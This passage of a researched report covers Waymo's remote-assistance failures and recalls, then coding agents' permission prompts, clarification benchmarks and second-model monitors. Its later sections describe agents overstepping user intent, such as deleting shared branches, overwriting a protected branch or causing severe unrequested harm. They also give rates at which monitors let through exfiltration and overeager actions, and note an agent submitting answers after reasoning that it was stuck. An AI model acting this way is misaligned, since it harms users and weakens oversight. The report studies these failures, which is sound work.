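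The system for distributing requests may also have worked badly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, soon after the power cut. He writes that he has seen inadequate systems for ranking and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and that these can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Staff can't clear such a jam efficiently if they treat every car separately, because answering a car at the back achieves nothing until the one in front has moved.

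### One cause, hundreds of requests

Waiting for confirmation was reasonable for a single car. A short delay at a dark junction does little harm, and a second opinion may prevent a crash. The flaw was assuming that the cars would need help at different times.

On an ordinary day, that assumption works well. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs 30 seconds of help every 50 minutes, for unrelated reasons. On average, about eight need help at any moment, and the number hardly ever exceeds 20, so a staff of 20 would be enough. The power cut made every car in the area more likely to need help at the same time, so the size of the fleet no longer evened out the demand. If each car asks every five minutes, the average rises to 83.

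The requests were also largely about the same power outage. Once a few answers had confirmed it, each further request was less useful. Staff didn't need to establish hundreds of times that the lights had failed, though they might still have spotted a hazard at a particular junction.

The cars also lacked a time limit like the one in Electric Elves, after which the software stops waiting for an answer and makes the decision itself. A limit would have carried risks, because a car that crosses a junction without an answer may make the mistake that the request was meant to prevent.

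### Waymo's changes and the city's objections

Waymo has since added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which informs every car there at once. A Waymo director told a city hearing that cars in such a region needn't contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also introduced a system for prioritizing problems and gave its hotline staff more training.

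Marking the region deals with the cause of the surge in requests, whereas hiring more staff would only let them handle more requests before a queue forms. But marking the region also removes a human check. Whether that makes the junctions more dangerous depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo hasn't published that figure.

The city's emergency chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, objected at the hearing that firefighters and police had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo called the power cut a novel challenge, but the transportation agency replied in its filing that power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen. The agency also described an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

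The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants to know where and for how long cars get stuck. In January 2026, Waymo refused to disclose even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo published the number three weeks later. At the hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

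Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current review of the rules. At the hearing, Waymo cited data showing that its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. This is a strong argument for the cars in general, but crash statistics don't include the harm caused when an ambulance arrives late.

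### Rules for remote assistance

San Francisco can't regulate driverless taxis itself. A California law, AB 1777, covers how they must deal with emergency services, including orders to keep out of an emergency area. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said the law allows 30 seconds for a response and pointed out that a dispatcher had waited 50 minutes.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. His office also announced plans for a bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how quickly signals must travel and what companies must report.

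A limit on signal delay would have done little for the cars in San Francisco. The delay differs by a tenth of a second between Waymo's American and overseas centres, while some cars stood still for minutes because nobody was free to answer. To address that, a rule would have to limit the total time between a request and its answer, including during a citywide emergency.

### Closed lanes and police signals in 2026

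Waymo's cars stopped too readily during the power cut, but on freeways in 2026 they kept following routes that were no longer valid. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that a ramp was closed. Miller's (2026) *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that in June, after more than a dozen incidents, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update and paused its freeway service.

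The problem came back after the service resumed. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. On 10 November, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

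The police were carrying out a *traffic break*, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This gives workers time to clear debris or deal with a crash further ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because the officer swerving across the road clearly wanted other drivers to stay back.

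In the terms used for Shakey, "lane open" is a precondition for driving along the lane. A map may have recorded it correctly that morning, but cones, a sign or a patrol car can make it false at any time. The lane may still look clear, so a monitor that checks only for obstacles will miss the closure. The monitor also has to detect that somebody has withdrawn permission to use the road.

Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of error. Waymo's staff respond to requests from the cars and don't watch them continuously, so they can't help if the software detects no uncertainty and sends no request.

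In November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet.

Waymo filed one recall because its cars didn't always obey hand signals from police or other officials to stay stopped at junctions. An officer's signal overrides a green light, so here too a car could follow the normal rules and still be wrong. Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the recall. Hogan points out that harder cases remain, such as a car losing sight of the officer, or a person without authority waving it through a red light.

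The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes Waymo as saying that a car may "inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane". At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

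## Coding agents: when to carry on and when to ask the user

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language-model agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Like a driverless taxi, it can stop and ask a person when it is unsure. But often only the user who set the task knows the answer, and that user may be busy.

### How a coding agent checks its own work

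Suppose a user asks an agent to make an online shop reject expired discount codes. The agent searches for the part of the program that applies discounts, writes a list of tasks as its plan, changes the code and runs the tests. An error message often means a precondition was false, for example because a file the agent tried to edit doesn't exist. A test checks an effect, here that an expired code no longer lowers the price.

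These checks are quick, but they can't detect a wrong guess about what the user wants. The user may want codes to expire at midnight in the customer's time zone, while the agent assumes the shop's. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably contain the same assumption and pass.

A coding agent may stop because it lacks a fact, such as which time zone to use, or because it needs permission, for instance to delete old codes from the live database. It may also stop because its plan has failed, for example when the tests still fail after several attempts and it has nothing left to try.

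### How often agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns lasted in Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

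New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching for trouble. The differences may also arise because experienced users set harder tasks, or because people who reach 750 sessions were more confident from the start.

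Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows the most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
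| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the interruptions in the first row probably supplied facts that the agent should have asked for.

Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in about 4.5%. Users also objected to the result after roughly 46% of their prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting that it didn't work. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in the versions that users saved.

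In Anthropic's data, the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The studies covered different users, and Anthropic may have counted more kinds of stop as requests for clarification. Both studies used language models to classify what happened, and neither shows how often the agent asked at the right moment.

### Why permission requests lose their value

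Claude Code originally asked for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Most commands that coding agents ask to run are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers, replacing one ordinary command per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

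Under the rule for valuing a check, whether approval requests are worthwhile depends on how often the user catches dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would take ten hours to put right, and each request takes five seconds of the user's time. A thousand requests then take 83 minutes. A user who catches every dangerous command saves ten hours, but one who catches 13.6% saves an average of 82 minutes, slightly less than the requests take, and one who catches 5% saves only 30 minutes.

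The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. But *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real work, following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

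People who review an agent's code carefully may pay less attention to its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

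Users also cannot judge some requests from what they display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In another 80 cases, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

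### Letting a second model decide

Claude Code's *auto mode* hands most of these decisions to another language model. Reading files needs no approval, nor does editing files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits. The second model checks most other actions. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons longer about anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's justifications for them.

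Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent finds matching branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. Claude Code's auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

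Codex has a similar system called Auto-review. The agent can work freely inside a *sandbox*, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the system's effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. The agent found another way to continue after 4 of the rejections, so it stopped to ask the user 3 times instead of 720.

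The table shows published error rates. An action is "overeager" if the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would allow.

| System | Test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, early version | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
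| Codex Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |

The early version of auto mode also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. That is a low rate, but dangerous actions are rare too. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, auto mode would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. It therefore makes sense for the agent to try another route before interrupting the user.

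The 17% miss rate is based on very few cases, but they are the most realistic ones. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

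Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. It also reports that, among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

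### Testing whether agents know when to ask

Auto mode decides whether an action is allowed, but it can't supply the time zone for the discount codes. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise that they need such a fact in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five details in each. One task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who reveals a detail only if asked about it.

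The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = missing details obtained / all missing details

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose five details are missing and an agent asks 50 questions, of which only four are relevant, each obtaining one missing detail. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. If it had obtained the same four details with only five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%. An agent that guesses instead of asking has lower recall and almost always fails the task, because the researchers chose details that nobody could work out or find by trial and error.

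The table shows results from spring 2026. An agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 36% | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% |
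| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues suggest that programming was harder because models have learned so many common solutions that they fill the gaps with a plausible one.

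Newer models score much higher. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77% and Grok 4.7 with 76%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% and GPT-5.4 scored 10%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved across both types. Better models can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.6's own score went from 24% to 38%. The ranking also doesn't show whether the new leaders ask fewer needless questions, since an agent can ask many and still solve the task.

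Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions by giving it 0.3 points for each useful question and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A further reward for the share of missing details found lowers this threshold somewhat. The model's questions improved, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa.

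Every HiL-Bench task has something missing, so an agent that always suspects a gap will always be right that there is one. *CONTRA* (2026) uses a stricter measure that also counts questions about fully specified tasks, where no questions are needed. *ClarEval* (2026) penalises agents for taking more turns than necessary, and found that most of the eleven agents it tested had no systematic way of asking for clarification.

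*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses larger jobs, with 100 tasks based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client as many questions as it likes, with no penalty for needless ones. It must then build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

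Li and colleagues also tested two weaker models with different amounts of information.

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore recovered more than half of the performance these models had lost to missing information. Some of the remaining loss came from misunderstanding. Across all nine models tested, agents gave wrong answers on 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

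### When a fact stops being true

An agent may also have the right information at the start and fail to notice when it changes. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests agents in a simulated set of everyday apps, such as email and shopping. Time passes and events happen while the agent works, so a message might arrive that changes an appointment it is arranging. The best model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, completed 42% of the tasks but failed those that depended on timing.

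GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models. The overall score also mixes several abilities, because some tasks involve ambiguous requests or cooperation with other agents. *DynaWeave* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by adding changes to existing tasks, so researchers can run the same task with and without the changes. LiveGeo made the same kind of comparison, and agents lost most of their score when the simulated city could change.

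Coding agents face an additional problem because many keep notes from one session to the next. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has recorded a branch as unprotected, meaning that the agent is allowed to overwrite the branch's history. The project has since protected the branch, but the agent relies on its old note and tries to overwrite the history. Blocking the command prevents the damage this time, but the agent will repeat the mistake in the next session unless someone corrects the note.

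Peng and colleagues examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat and found 40 probable cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence that it no longer applied. Their system, StateWise, works in four steps before an action that could have lasting effects:

1. It removes or changes one note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the note matters.
2. It checks whether each note that matters is still true. It looks up facts that the computer can reveal, such as whether the branch is protected, and asks the user only about their intentions.
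3. It corrects the note for future sessions.
4. The agent makes a new plan, and a separate check approves or stops the new action.

The first step uses the rule from the road example that a check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Agents acted correctly in 93.3% of 150 test cases with StateWise and 38.7% without it. Every case had faulty notes, so the results don't show how much StateWise's extra planning would slow down ordinary work, where most notes are probably correct.

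### Should agents ask more or less?

The argument for asking more often is that a wrong guess gets harder to undo as the agent builds on it. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing the wrong time zone, and a question takes five minutes of the user's attention. If the user would spot the error immediately and fix it in a minute, a guess wastes 0.3 minutes on average, so the agent should carry on. If the error would take two hours to fix later, a guess wastes 36 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

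Li and colleagues' results support this view, since GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 6% to 49% when it could ask questions. Field data from Baumann and colleagues also support it, and they argue that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. But the benchmarks exaggerate the need to ask, because their designers deliberately removed details that no agent could guess. Many of the objections in the field data may also concern ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented.

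The case for asking less is that every request uses attention the user may need for a more important one. Trębacz and colleagues argue that too many requests make people less safe, because people start approving them without understanding them or turn the checks off. Anthropic advises against rules that would require a human to approve every action. Both companies benefit if their agents can work longer unsupervised, but the independent studies of approval habits also suggest that agents should ask less.

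That evidence mainly concerns permission, though, not questions about what the user wants. In Anthropic's own figures, users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people treat the two differently. Permission requests also rarely reveal the problems that users most need to correct. According to Wu and colleagues, developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that an agent can do all of these without running a forbidden command.

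So agents should probably ask for permission less often and ask about the user's intentions more often, though none of these studies tested that combination by varying how often agents asked during real work. The best time to ask is also unclear. In the conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed on average 69% of the later requirements in the first quarter of the exchange, which favours asking early. But when Trinh and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.6 ask its questions before looking at the database, it found only 11% of the missing details, compared with 61% when it could explore first. An agent that reads the code and then presents a plan with its open questions would catch many gaps before they become hard to fix, but it would still need to stop and ask about those it finds later.

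Agents would need to ask permission even less often if their actions were easier to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and over half of the answers were clear limits, visible actions or reversible changes. If an agent backs up the old discount codes before deleting them, for example, the user can restore them. The backup doesn't help if the agent guesses the wrong time zone, because the user has to notice the error first.
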